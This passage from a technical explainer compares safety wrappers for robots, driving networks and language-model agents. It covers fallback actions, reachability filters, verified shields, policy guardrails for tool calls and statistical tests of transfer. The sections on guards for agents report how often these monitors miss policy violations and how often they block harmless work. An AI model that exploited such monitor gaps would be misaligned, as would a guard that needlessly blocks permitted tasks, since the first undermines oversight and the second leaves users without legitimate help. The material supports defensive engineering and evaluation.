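Each algorithm had a different best wrapper. Masking ranked first with TD3 and last with continuous PPO. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation in the results, but the table gives little reason to expect that a method chosen for one agent will be best for another, even in the same environment.

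Penalizing the agent for each intervention improved the average results of both replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues found replacement the easiest to implement for continuous actions. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable mathematical formulation, because small numerical errors sometimes prevented it from finding any safe action, and it therefore still needed a fail-safe controller. Their version of masking for continuous actions requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, so it cannot be used for the braking car above.

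### When stopping is dangerous

Many designers use "stop" or "do nothing" as the fallback. Pranger and Könighofer mention both as simple choices for a shield that replaces actions. Their tool also lets the user pick the action with the lowest calculated risk, or the safe action that the agent values most. A fixed action saves calculation, but it has to be safe in every state where the wrapper might use it, and whether it is depends on the environment.

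| Fallback action | An environment where it is safe | An environment where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | A dry tile near lava | A tile on a patrolling opponent's route |
| Brake to a halt | An empty warehouse aisle | A level crossing, or a motorway with a lorry close behind |
| Cut the motor power | A wheeled robot on a flat floor | A drone in the air |
| Refuse the next tool call | A travel assistant that has not yet changed a booking | A travel assistant that has cancelled the old flight but not booked the new one |

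The top row describes two situations that MiniGridSafe can represent, and the slippery cliff adds a third. On its tilted tiles, the agent can slide in the direction of the tilt whatever action it chooses, so standing still doesn't protect it if the tile tilts towards the lava.

In software, "do nothing" often means sending zeros to all the motors, which has different effects on different machines. In Krasowski and colleagues' equations for the drone, zero thrust leaves gravity as the only force, so the drone would fall about 4.9 metres in the first second, ignoring air resistance. A wrapper moved from a wheeled robot to a drone could therefore detect every danger correctly and still cause a crash by sending zeros as its substitute action.

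A guarantee can also hide this problem. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the safety requirement to exclude unavoidable collisions caused by other agents. A car that stops on a motorway may satisfy this weaker requirement even if a lorry then hits it from behind. The requirement would be less troubling in a warehouse where all the vehicles move at walking pace.

### A safe action in every reachable state

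A wrapper can replace a dangerous action only if a safe one exists. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if every state it can lead to meets the safety requirement and offers at least one verified safe action. If the system starts in a state with a verified safe action, a wrapper that sends only such actions will always have another available until the task ends. This guarantee fails if the system ever reaches a state without one.

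On the wet road, the wrapper with the 16-metre rule intervenes too late. At 15 m/s, braking alone cannot prevent a collision once the obstacle is closer than 29.6 metres. At 20 metres, the wrapper still lets the car continue because its dry-road model predicts that the car can stop with more than 4 metres to spare. When the wrapper intervenes at 16 metres, full braking is the best action left, but it cannot prevent the collision.

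A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can make the same mistake even with a perfect model. Könighofer and colleagues calculate the risk over the next k steps and warn that the agent may end up where every action is dangerous. For example, a robot might enter a corridor too narrow to turn round in while another robot is coming the other way. If they would meet after 12 steps and k is 10, the shield detects no danger at the entrance. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a k larger than the number of steps between neighbouring decision points. A k that is large enough for one building may therefore be too small for another with longer corridors.

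Software has to return some action even when none is safe. In that case, MiniGridSafe's shield permits the actions with the lowest risk, and the relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues always permits at least the safest action. This keeps the program running, but in a bad state even the safest action could carry a 90% risk.

Some projection methods avoid such states by keeping a complete plan in reserve. They allow an action only after finding a sequence of further actions that ends in a region where a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, that region might mean being stopped in a lay-by. If the next calculation fails, the system continues with the previous plan. When obstacles move, the region can change over time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the guarantee in that case.

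Covering more environments can make a safe action harder to find. Fulton and Platzer's proof assumes that at least one action is acceptable under every model still on the list, and each added model can rule out more actions. For example, a car must slow down if one model puts ice ahead of it, but keep its speed if another puts a lorry behind it that cannot stop in time. Unless the car can change lanes or avoid both dangers some other way, no action is acceptable under both models, even if only one of the dangers is real.

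## General wrappers and their cost against bespoke ones

A wrapper built for many environments can run out of acceptable actions if it has to satisfy several models of the world. Engineers also have to build the general layer before it protects anything, and then fit it to each environment. They accept these drawbacks because a bespoke wrapper is built for one environment, and they would have to start again for the next.

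### One filter for several robot bodies

Two robot arms can move their hands along the same line while their elbows take different paths, so a movement that is safe for one may knock over a glass beside the other. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) nevertheless expect in *CrossSafe* that much of the judgement about safety will carry over between arms, because any arm has to detect the obstacle and move away from it, even if the joint movements differ.

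Their filter uses a calculation from control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Let h(s) be the distance between robot and obstacle in state s, with a negative value if they overlap. The value of the state is

V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of h]

V(s) is the smallest gap that will occur if the robot does its best to avoid a collision. If V(s) is negative, no policy can prevent one. Calculating V(s) exactly is impractical for a robot with two arms and several cameras, so one neural network estimates the value of each proposed action. If the estimate is negative, a second network supplies a substitute action.

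Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy had already run this calculation inside a model learned from camera images, with a trained classifier in place of h (*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, 2025). Their robot arm learned to avoid spilling sweets from an open bag, which is hard to express as a distance. The filter also worked with bags of other colours, but the researchers note that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the training data.

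CrossSafe again uses a distance for h but varies the robot. It describes each robot as a list with one entry per moving link. Each entry gives the link's position, orientation and speed, and its relation to nearby objects. Positions are divided by the arm's reach, so similar poses have similar values on long and short arms. The networks accept lists of any length, so they can run on a robot with an extra joint.

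Tabbara and colleagues tested this in simulation on five two-armed robots and five tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls. They put a drinks carton in the robot's way and used a planner that ignored it. Their main measure is the collision rate (CR), the percentage of evaluation episodes in which the robot or an object it held touched the carton. They trained five filters, each on four of the robots, and tested each filter on the remaining robot without further training.

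| Robot | CR without a filter | CR, robot included in training | CR, robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

On a robot left out of training, the filter cut the average collision rate by 14.3 percentage points, but the robot still hit the carton in half the episodes. The gain varied widely between robots. The Franka is the hardest test because it has seven joints per arm and the others have six. The filter prevented 14 collisions in 250 episodes on the Franka, which could be due to chance. On the Piper, collisions became more frequent.

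Even the robots left out of CrossSafe's training may not have been entirely new to it. CrossSafe uses a pretrained network, HoloBrain-0, to process the camera images and the robot's pose, and Tabbara and colleagues say that HoloBrain-0's training may have included those robots.

The experiment also included five specialist filters, each trained on a single robot. On their own robots, the specialists averaged a collision rate of 37.6%, against 39.8% for the general filters on robots they had trained on. The specialists completed fewer tasks, 18.7% against 23.7%. On unfamiliar robots, the specialists had a collision rate of 54.4%, against 49.8% for the general filters. Every model trained for two days on one graphics processor, so covering four robots with specialists would take eight days of computing instead of two. In this experiment, generality had only a small downside on familiar robots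 and helped somewhat on new ones, although neither kind of filter was good enough to rely on.

### A verified shield with a narrow input

CrossSafe offers no formal guarantee, and current verification tools cannot provide one for networks as large as those that process images and instructions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids the problem by splitting the robot's policy in two. In its framework, FEARL, a large controller condenses the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module combines that list with a few sensor readings and chooses the action. The module has only two layers of 32 units, so a program can check its behavior across its whole range of inputs.

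For an indoor robot, the readings are 11 distances from a LiDAR, a laser rangefinder that scans the half-circle ahead. A simplified safety property, with an invented distance, is that the module must not choose "forward" if the obstacle straight ahead is closer than 0.3 metres. The property covers every list the controller could send, so it holds even if the controller misreads the image completely.

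The program certifies the regions of input where the module obeys such properties. In the main indoor simulation, it took 25 minutes to certify 78.9% of the possible inputs. The certificate is statistical, giving 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. For inputs outside that region, a shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The shielded robots had no safety violations in any of the simulated environments. The shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions, but that figure is a poor measure of how much it reduced task success. The 1.13% was for an indoor robot controlled by an off-the-shelf vision-language model, whose success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2% with the shield on. In the other environments, success fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

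Corsi and colleagues then moved a version that navigates without a map onto a physical robot, with no retraining or new verification. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield on, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% with it off, and reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes either way. Eighteen episodes are too few to show that collisions are rare, but the shield clearly helped outside the simulator.

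The choice of sensor probably explains much of this success. A distance to the nearest obstacle means the same in a simulated room and a real one, whatever the layout. FEARL's outdoor version instead reads the robot's position and heading within a 16-by-16-metre area, so its certificate depends on where the edges of that area are. Corsi and colleagues' method is general, but they wrote separate properties for each environment, five indoors and ten outdoors, and ran a separate verification each time, so each certificate is bespoke.

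A narrow input also leaves out any danger the sensors cannot detect. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table. A LiDAR that scans horizontally could miss a staircase leading down.

### A guard trained on many policies

The rules for language-model agents differ from one company to the next. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail that reads the company's policy along with the user's request, the proposed tool call and the visible state of the system.

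The examples were generated in Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated services with working databases and tools. The rules fall into ten families, including amount limits, time windows, access to other people's records and approval for large amounts. A template for amount limits might become "no transfer above $500" in one service and a cap on refunds in another. One language model writes requests that invite a violation, and a second, which has not seen the policy, proposes tool calls. The simulator runs the calls so that a program can check whether they broke the rule.

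The training data came from 698 scenarios and the tests from 254 others. Of the test scenarios, 67 were labelled "out-of-domain" and came from groups that were not in the training data. Scenarios belong to the same group if their names differ only in the final number, so a new group is not necessarily a new kind of business. The simulator family, the ten families of rules, the templates and the procedure for generating cases were the same in training and testing. The tests therefore measure how the guard handles new tools and records under familiar kinds of rule.

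The next table includes three collections from outside Agent World Model. A violation counts as missed if at least one forbidden call goes through, and a harmless case counts as blocked if the guard stops any call in it.

| Test | Violations missed, before and after training | Harmless cases blocked, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios, familiar groups | 19.63%, 8.22% | 3.55%, 7.48% |
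| New scenarios, new groups | 17.11%, 7.89% | 1.97%, 5.92% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 9.93%, 9.93% | 8.95%, 8.64% |
| VIOLA (teams of agents) | 27.08%, 18.75% | 61.11%, 66.67% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld (simulated tool responses) | 20.00%, 2.22% | Up by about 13.3 points |

In Agent World Model, training more than halved the missed violations and at least doubled the needless blocks, partly because the guard began to block calls it would previously have only flagged. The guard rates each call from 0 to 4, and only a 4 blocks it. The untrained guard already flagged most violations. If a rating of 2 ("verify") also blocked the call, it would miss 3.18% of violations in the familiar groups, and the trained guard would miss 2.99%.

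Outside Agent World Model, needless blocks are the larger problem. On VIOLA, the trained guard interfered with 12 of the 18 harmless records. Each record contains about 15 calls. If errors were independent, a needless-block rate of 7% per call would produce

1 − (1 − 0.07)^15 ≈ 66%

of records with at least one block. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that needless blocks limit how far the guard can move without more training.

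The researchers kept a test case only if an executable check could give a definite verdict on it, so the obvious comparison is between the guard and a set of hand-coded checks, but they did not run it. They recommend the guard for policies that exist only as text, and accept that complete executable checks can be used where someone has written them.

### The case for bespoke checks

Writing the checks for an agent with a limited job may be easier than it sounds. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, reviews 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and finds that 85% state no requirement that anyone could verify. Of the 80, 61% give the agent no safety rules, and another 24% give only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining it. A general guard that scores well on such a benchmark has matched the benchmark designers'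 unstated expectations, which may differ from those of the company that deploys the guard.

Only seven benchmarks had verifiable rules. Five of these stated rules for the agent as a whole, and all five concerned agents with a fixed set of tasks and tools, such as airline customer service agents. When the tasks and tools are fixed, it is possible to list what each tool may do.

The researchers then examined 126 requirements for three agents and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. The share was 42 of 51 for an airline assistant, 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. A language model had written the medical policy, so the other two policies are better evidence about real rules. Of the 93, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it.

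These checks did not make the agents less useful. All the agents had the full policy in their instructions, with or without the checks.

| Agent | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
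| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations of the coded rules necessarily fell to zero, because the same code defines and blocks them. The gains in completed tasks are more informative, though the airline agent's gains could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the error message helps because it names the rule and lets the agent try something else. Sah's agents rarely recovered from a block in a similar airline setting, so useful feedback may matter as much as the decision to block.

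Bespoke checks still need someone who knows the domain. The researchers left out ten enforceable medical requirements, such as the correct dosage units for each drug, because they had no medical expert. They also had to add information to 6 of the airline's 16 tools so that the checks could work, and that effort would not help with the car.

The remaining 26% of requirements depend on meaning. No simple check can determine whether an assistant has invented a fact, or whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation" would turn away people who ask for their money back in other words.

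### Five rules for driving

Hand-written rules can apply more widely when they refer to physical quantities. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard with five rules to TransFuser v6, a neural network that drives a simulated car. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule limits acceleration or steering. If a command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that obeys all the limits.

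Most of the rules compare the car's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop in the available distance d:

v = √(2ad)

where a is the assumed deceleration. With a = 4 m/s² and d = 18 metres (invented numbers), the limit is 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. This works for any obstacle at that distance, whether or not the driving network recognises it. As in the earlier braking examples, the assumed deceleration still has to suit the road.

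The test used Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built to measure how well driving networks cope with unfamiliar scenes. It has 100 pairs of short routes in one simulated town. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but the second changes the hazard's appearance, position or behaviour. For example, an animal might replace a pedestrian, or a wall painted with a picture of a road might block the way. The seven driving networks that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested scored on average 16.3% lower on the unfamiliar routes.

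That score is the harmonic mean of two others, the driving score (progress along the route, reduced for each offence) and the success rate:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

With the guard, TransFuser v6's HM fell from 91.7 to 89.4 on familiar scenes, a relative drop of 2.5%, but rose from 74.8 to 80.6 on unfamiliar ones, a relative gain of 7.8%. The share of unfamiliar routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, and the share with a vehicle collision fell from 4.7% to 3.3%. However, the guard also caused delays. The share of routes penalized for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more routes ran out of time.

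Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took the unguarded scores from the public leaderboard and ran only the guarded car themselves, so some of the change may come from differences between the two set-ups. The scenes were also unfamiliar only in that they differed from the examples the driving network had learned from, and the rules were not learned from examples. The results support adding simple physical rules to a learned driver, but they don't show that the rules would work in another simulator or on a real road.

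The result for Fail2Drive's own rule-based driver calls for similar caution. The driver lost less than 2% on the unfamiliar routes, but it reads exact positions from the simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it by hand to handle the new scenes.

### Comparing the options

| | CrossSafe | FEARL | AgentPolicyForge | Symbolic checks | Driving guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None | Statistical, for stated sensor properties | None | Exact for the coded rules | Depends on correct perception and braking figures |
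| Missed dangers | Collisions in 49.8% of episodes on new robots | None in the reported tests | About 8% in its own simulator, 18.75% on VIOLA | None that the rules cover, all that they don't | Collisions reduced but not eliminated |
| Needless blocks | Not reported | Not reported | 6% to 7% in its own simulator, 67% on VIOLA | Not reported, but task success did not fall | More slow driving and timeouts |
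| Delay | 73 ms per step | Up to 55 minutes of verification beforehand | One language-model call per tool call | Very small | A small calculation per step |
| Upkeep | Retraining | New properties and verification | New policy text, or retraining for new kinds of rule | Code changes when tools or policies change | Changes to rules and constants |
| Ease of audit | Low | High for the properties, low for the controller | Moderate: it cites a clause and a reason | High | High: each correction traces to a rule |

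The figures for missed dangers come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the five systems. The rows on guarantees and audit are safer to compare, and the bespoke checks are strongest on both. If a bespoke check wrongly refuses a cancellation, an engineer can find the line of code responsible. AgentPolicyForge's guard also gives a reason for its verdict, but the guard is a language model, and the reason it states may not be what produced the verdict.

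A wrapper can be too slow to use on a real robot. CrossSafe's simulated robots take 25 steps per second, which leaves 40 milliseconds for each step, but the filter needs 73. A simulator can wait for the filter to finish, which a moving arm can't do. HoloBrain-0 takes about 60 of the 73 milliseconds, so a robot that already used it for ordinary control would need only about 13 more for the filter.

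Both kinds of wrapper have maintenance drawbacks. A company with 20 bespoke wrappers may have to make the same correction 20 times, and may forget one. A shared wrapper needs only one correction, but a mistake in it affects all 20 environments at once, and it must be retested in every environment after each change.

### When a general wrapper pays for itself

Suppose a general layer costs G to build and a to adapt to each environment, while a bespoke wrapper costs b per environment. For n environments, the general approach costs G + na and the bespoke approach costs nb. The two are equal when

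n = G / (b − a)

With invented figures of 60 engineer-days for the general layer, 8 for a bespoke wrapper and 2 for each adaptation,

n = 60 / (8 − 2) = 10 environments.

With 10 environments, both approaches take 80 days. Bespoke wrappers take less time with 5 environments (40 days against 70), and the general wrapper takes less with 20 (100 days against 160).

The result is very sensitive to a, which is also the hardest number to predict. If each adaptation takes 5 days instead of 2, the break-even point doubles to 20 environments. If it takes 8, the general layer never breaks even. A guard that blocks two-thirds of harmless records in a new setting, as AgentPolicyForge's did on VIOLA, would probably need more than a quick adjustment.

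Testing each environment does not change the break-even point if it takes equally long for both approaches, because it adds the same amount to a and b. Upkeep can change it. Suppose that over three years the general layer needs another 30 days of work in total, while each bespoke wrapper needs 3 days and each adaptation 1.5. Then

n = (60 + 30) / [(8 + 3) − (2 + 1.5)] = 90 / 7.5 = 12 environments.

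The formula also assumes that both approaches are equally safe. If the general wrapper misses more dangers, the cost of the extra accidents should be included in a. Where a single accident would be unacceptable, saving engineer-days is not enough to justify the general wrapper.

### A general core with local rules

A layered design uses a general wrapper for dangers that recur in many environments and adds a few local rules for the rest. The Carnegie Mellon researchers recommend code for every requirement that code can enforce, and a language-model judge for important requirements that depend on meaning. An airline could write its own checks on ticket ownership and flights already flown, and use a shared guardrail to look for invented facts. UniGuard's training on several formats would be useful in the shared guardrail, since each airline's logs may look different.

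The simplest arrangement allows an action only if both the core and the local rules accept it. If each layer misses a share β of dangerous actions and blocks a share α of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, together they miss β₁ × β₂ of dangerous actions and block 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) of harmless ones. As a made-up example, if the core misses 20% of dangerous actions and blocks 7% of harmless ones, while the local rules miss 10% and block 2%, the combination misses 2% of dangerous actions and blocks 8.9% of harmless ones.

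Assuming that the two layers miss dangers independently is optimistic, because a new tool without a local rule may also be unlike anything in the core's training data. Both layers could then miss the same dangers. In the worst case, the core misses everything the local rules miss, and the combined rate stays at 10%.

Designers can reduce needless blocks by assigning each decision to only one layer. For example, the ownership check, not the judge, would determine whether a ticket belongs to the user. But no second layer would then catch a mistake in the ownership check.

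ActGov's permissions were drawn from one benchmark's tasks, which may be why its policy was so restrictive on another. Lists of permitted tools, recipients and actions therefore belong in the local layer, where someone can rebuild them for each environment.

On a robot, the fallback action must also satisfy every layer. If a filter like CrossSafe's swings an arm away from a carton, the new movement could take the arm into an area that a local rule reserves for people. The local rule must therefore apply to the new movement as well as the original command. If both break the rule, the robot needs another fallback that is safe in that workplace.

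## Testing whether a wrapper transfers

Testing whether a wrapper, general or bespoke, transfers requires environments that were not used to build it and other wrappers to compare it with in those environments. As a running example, suppose a company has built a wrapper for delivery robots in one warehouse and wants to use it in its other warehouses. All figures for these warehouses are invented.

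### Setting up the test

The company starts by naming the population of environments it wants to make a claim about. "Our warehouses in Europe" works because someone can list the warehouses and draw some at random. "Any indoor space" is much harder to sample, since nobody has a list and a few buildings chosen for convenience won't represent the whole population.

Next, the company sets some warehouses aside before design begins. These held-out environments must not influence the rules, the training data or the thresholds. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) did this with simulated diabetes patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Each patient counts as an environment with its own dynamics because bodies respond differently to insulin and food. The agents, which recommend insulin doses and meals, trained on one patient in each age group and were then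 tested on nine others.

Held-out environments work best when the designers cannot see them. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a programme that tests AI models on datasets their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Designers also have to keep test cases separate from the validation set, which is the set of examples they use to choose between versions. *SafeCoEvo* (2026), which adapts guardrails for language-model agents as they run, keeps its test scenarios out of both the adaptation data and the validation set.

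Before the test, the engineers freeze the wrapper's code, weights and thresholds. If the wrapper is designed to adapt to new environments, they freeze the adaptation procedure and count every error the wrapper makes while it adapts.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested a wrapper of this kind in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Each episode has a budget for "cost", which the agent runs up through actions such as stepping on hazards. The wrapper estimates how much more cost each possible action will lead to, and makes an action less likely if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. Its network weights stay fixed, but its estimates use the agent's growing experience of the new environment.

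With two simulated robots, Point and Car, agents using this wrapper initially had a higher cost than the baseline agent. They became safer than the baseline only in the third episode with Point and the second with Car. The reported cost reductions of 25.3% and 19.7% exclude the earlier episodes, which should be counted if every episode risks a real collision.

The wrapper also multiplied the remaining budget by 1.25 in some benchmarks and by 1.5 in others. In a transfer test, engineers would have to fix this multiplier in advance or choose it by a rule that doesn't use results from the test environments.

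### Changing one thing, then several

Engineers can freeze the wrapper and change one feature of the original environment at a time to find out which part fails, but they have to test changes together to see how they interact. Suppose the wrapper misses 2% of dangerous actions in the original warehouse, 3% when the floor is smoother and 4% when the aisles are narrower. If the two effects added up, the wrapper would miss 5% in a warehouse with both changes. But a robot takes longer to stop on a smooth floor and has less room to do so in a narrow aisle, so the combined rate might be 15%.

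Starting with the combined test makes a failure hard to explain. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) takes the hidden parameters of its dynamics from two ranges not used in training, 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, and adds obstacles in the same tests. This is demanding, but if a wrapper failed, it would be unclear whether the dynamics or the obstacles had caused it. The diabetes tests also changed two things at once, using new patients and runs of seven simulated days instead of the one day used in training.

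### Four comparisons and three gaps

In each held-out environment, the same agent should run without a wrapper, with a wrapper that blocks everything, with the moved wrapper, and with a wrapper built for that environment. In one new warehouse, the results might be:

| Condition | Missed dangers | Needless blocks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Block everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
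| Moved wrapper | 12% | 30% | 45% |
| Wrapper built for this warehouse | 4% | 6% | 72% |

The transfer gap is the difference between the moved wrapper and the local one, measured in the new environment. Let β be the missed-danger rate, α the needless-block rate and τ the share of tasks completed. The three gaps are

- missed dangers: β(moved) − β(local) = 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points
- needless blocks: α(moved) − α(local) = 30 − 6 = 24 points
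- task success: τ(local) − τ(moved) = 72 − 45 = 27 points

A positive gap means the moved wrapper is worse. The gaps need to be reported separately because a wrapper can do well on one and badly on another. For example, when Zhang and colleagues moved ActGov's policy to AgentDyn, the gap in harmless tasks completed was 50 points, but slightly fewer attacks succeeded than under the local policy.

A fair comparison of α and β also requires every wrapper to evaluate the same proposed actions. In a live run, a wrapper that stops a robot at the warehouse door never evaluates the actions the robot would propose near a forklift. Engineers can instead test each wrapper on the same recorded and labelled set of proposals, then measure accidents and task success in live runs.

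A run without the wrapper can show that the wrapper is doing harm. In the diabetes tests, Kwon and colleagues found that a wrapper with fixed rules often did worse than none. It responded to high blood sugar with large insulin doses, which pushed the level too low, and then recommended food, which sent it back up. Without the comparison, someone might have blamed the swings on difficult patients.

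For the baseline run, engineers should switch the wrapper off and leave the agent otherwise unchanged. The main baseline in the Q-Barrier paper is instead an agent trained without the wrapper's additional components, so the comparison combines the effect of the wrapper with the effect of different training.

A test run that blocks every action shows how safe the agent could be by refusing to act. Such a run would have earned a perfect catastrophe score in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, which treats running out of time as an acceptable failure and reports solved levels separately. In a warehouse, the same run also tests the fallback action that replaces each blocked one.

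Comparing the transferred wrapper with a local one, built for the new environment, helps show whether poor results come from bad transfer or from an environment that is hard for any wrapper. Building a local wrapper takes little work in the grid worlds where Pranger and Könighofer's tool generates models automatically. In a real warehouse, it could take as much work as the company hoped to save by reusing the old wrapper, so the company might build local wrappers for only a few randomly chosen held-out sites.

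A gap should also be read alongside the results that produced it. In the diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues measured a different gap, between each agent's results on its training patient and on new patients, with no wrapper. For seven of the eight training algorithms, patients' time in the healthy blood-sugar range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. With the eighth, PCPO, it rose by 2 points, but only to 39%. PCPO had the best gap because it was already doing badly on its training patient.

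These three gaps can still leave out harms specific to the environment. Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield that predicts each patient's blood sugar. For patients with type 2 diabetes and no insulin pump, it increased one agent's time in the healthy range by 4.46 points but also increased the relative variability of blood sugar by 4.39 points. A test that recorded only time in range would have shown only the improvement.

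### New settings and new kinds of environment

The Q-Barrier paper distinguishes two ways of holding out environments. In its "unseen ID" (in-distribution) tests, a simulated robot has to run at a target speed. During training, that speed is multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 2.0, and the test uses 100 held-out settings from the same range. An agent trained at 1.2 and 1.4 can probably handle 1.3 by interpolating between what it learned at those two settings.

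The "structural OOD" tests (OOD means out-of-distribution) change where things are. An agent has to find a goal and avoid obstacles that it cannot see, using only the rewards and costs it encounters. If d is the distance from the centre of the map, goals and obstacles appear at a location with probability proportional to

- exp(−αd) in training
- exp(αd) in testing

where α here sets the strength of the shift. With α = 0.5, a location 4 units from the centre is about 0.14 times as likely as the centre in training, and about 7.4 times as likely in testing. The agent therefore has to deal with regions near the edge that it rarely had reason to learn about. Kwon and colleagues consider this a stricter test because held-out goals from the training distribution may be solvable by interpolation.

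New speeds are a weaker test because success supports a narrower claim, even if some wrappers do worse on them. The Q-Barrier wrapper had its worst trade-off on a speed task with HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, where it cut safety cost by 81% but reward by 39%. On the shifted maps, it eventually had a lower cost than the baseline without losing reward.

Even the shifted maps belong to the same family of environments as the training maps, with the same robot, sensors, actions and kinds of hazard. Kwon and colleagues trained a separate wrapper for each benchmark and didn't try the map wrapper on the running robots. For the warehouse company, new floor plans would be comparable to new speeds or shifted maps, depending on how they were chosen. A hospital, or a simulator written by another team, would be a different kind of environment, and success in new warehouses would be weak evidence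 of success there.

### What a clean run can show

A wrapper that has had no failures in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. To find out how high it could be, suppose each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so n trials in a row are clean with probability

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance:

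(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The formula assumes that

- the trials are a random sample from the population the claim is about
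- the result of one trial doesn't affect or predict the result of another
- the wrapper stays the same throughout
- the engineers chose the number of trials in advance, and didn't stop as soon as the results looked good
- the test detects every failure.

Corsi and colleagues' shielded robot had no collisions in 18 real-world episodes, so the upper bound on its collision rate is about 15% of episodes. All the episodes took place in one indoor setting, so this bound applies only there.

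### Episodes are not environments

In the formula, a trial can be an episode or an environment, but the two give bounds on different things. If the wrapper has no failures in 10,000 independent episodes in one warehouse, the bound on its failure rate in that warehouse is about 0.03%. To bound the share of warehouses where the wrapper fails, the company has to count each warehouse as one trial. If it draws 5 warehouses at random and finds no failures in any of them, the wrapper could still fail in up to 45% of the population. To lower the bound to 5%, it would need 59 randomly drawn warehouses with no failures.

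Running more episodes in the same five warehouses wouldn't change this. Suppose that 30% of warehouses have an open loading dock, and the wrapper doesn't recognise the edge. The chance that five random warehouses all lack a dock is

0.7^5 ≈ 17%

In that case the robots could run for 10,000 episodes, or a million, without ever meeting the danger.

The company also has to define a "failing" warehouse and run enough episodes in each warehouse to detect failure. If the definition is "at least one collision in 200 episodes", a warehouse with a collision rate of 1 in 1,000 episodes will pass about 82% of the time. The 5% bound then applies only to warehouses that would fail this test, and some warehouses that pass could still be dangerous over a year of use.

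*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the paper, estimates for the larger population have wider margins of error, and a difference between two models that is significant on the test may not be significant for that population.

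The same statistical model separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at one question. For wrappers, it would separate variation between environments from variation between episodes in one environment. A wrapper that fails in 1% of episodes in every warehouse has the same average failure rate as one that fails in every episode in 1% of warehouses, but the second would be far more dangerous for the people who work in those warehouses.

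When errors cluster by environment, additional episodes contain less information than their number suggests. If N episodes are divided equally between environments, with m in each, a common approximation for the number of independent episodes they are worth is

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between environments. With 10,000 episodes in 5 warehouses, m is 2,000. If ρ is 0.1, the episodes are worth about 50 independent ones.

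On robots left out of training, Tabbara and colleagues' CrossSafe filter reduced the collision rate by about 14 percentage points over 1,250 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be a reduction of about 10 to 18 points. But the episodes came from only five robots, whose results ranged from a 35-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Treating each robot as one observation widens the interval to between a 33-point reduction and a 5-point increase. The filter helped these five robots on average, but five is too few to be confident that it would help the average robot of this kind. Even the wider interval is approximate, because the researchers didn't choose the robots at random and the five filters tested on them shared much of their training data.

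### Tuning on the test, and leaving out failures

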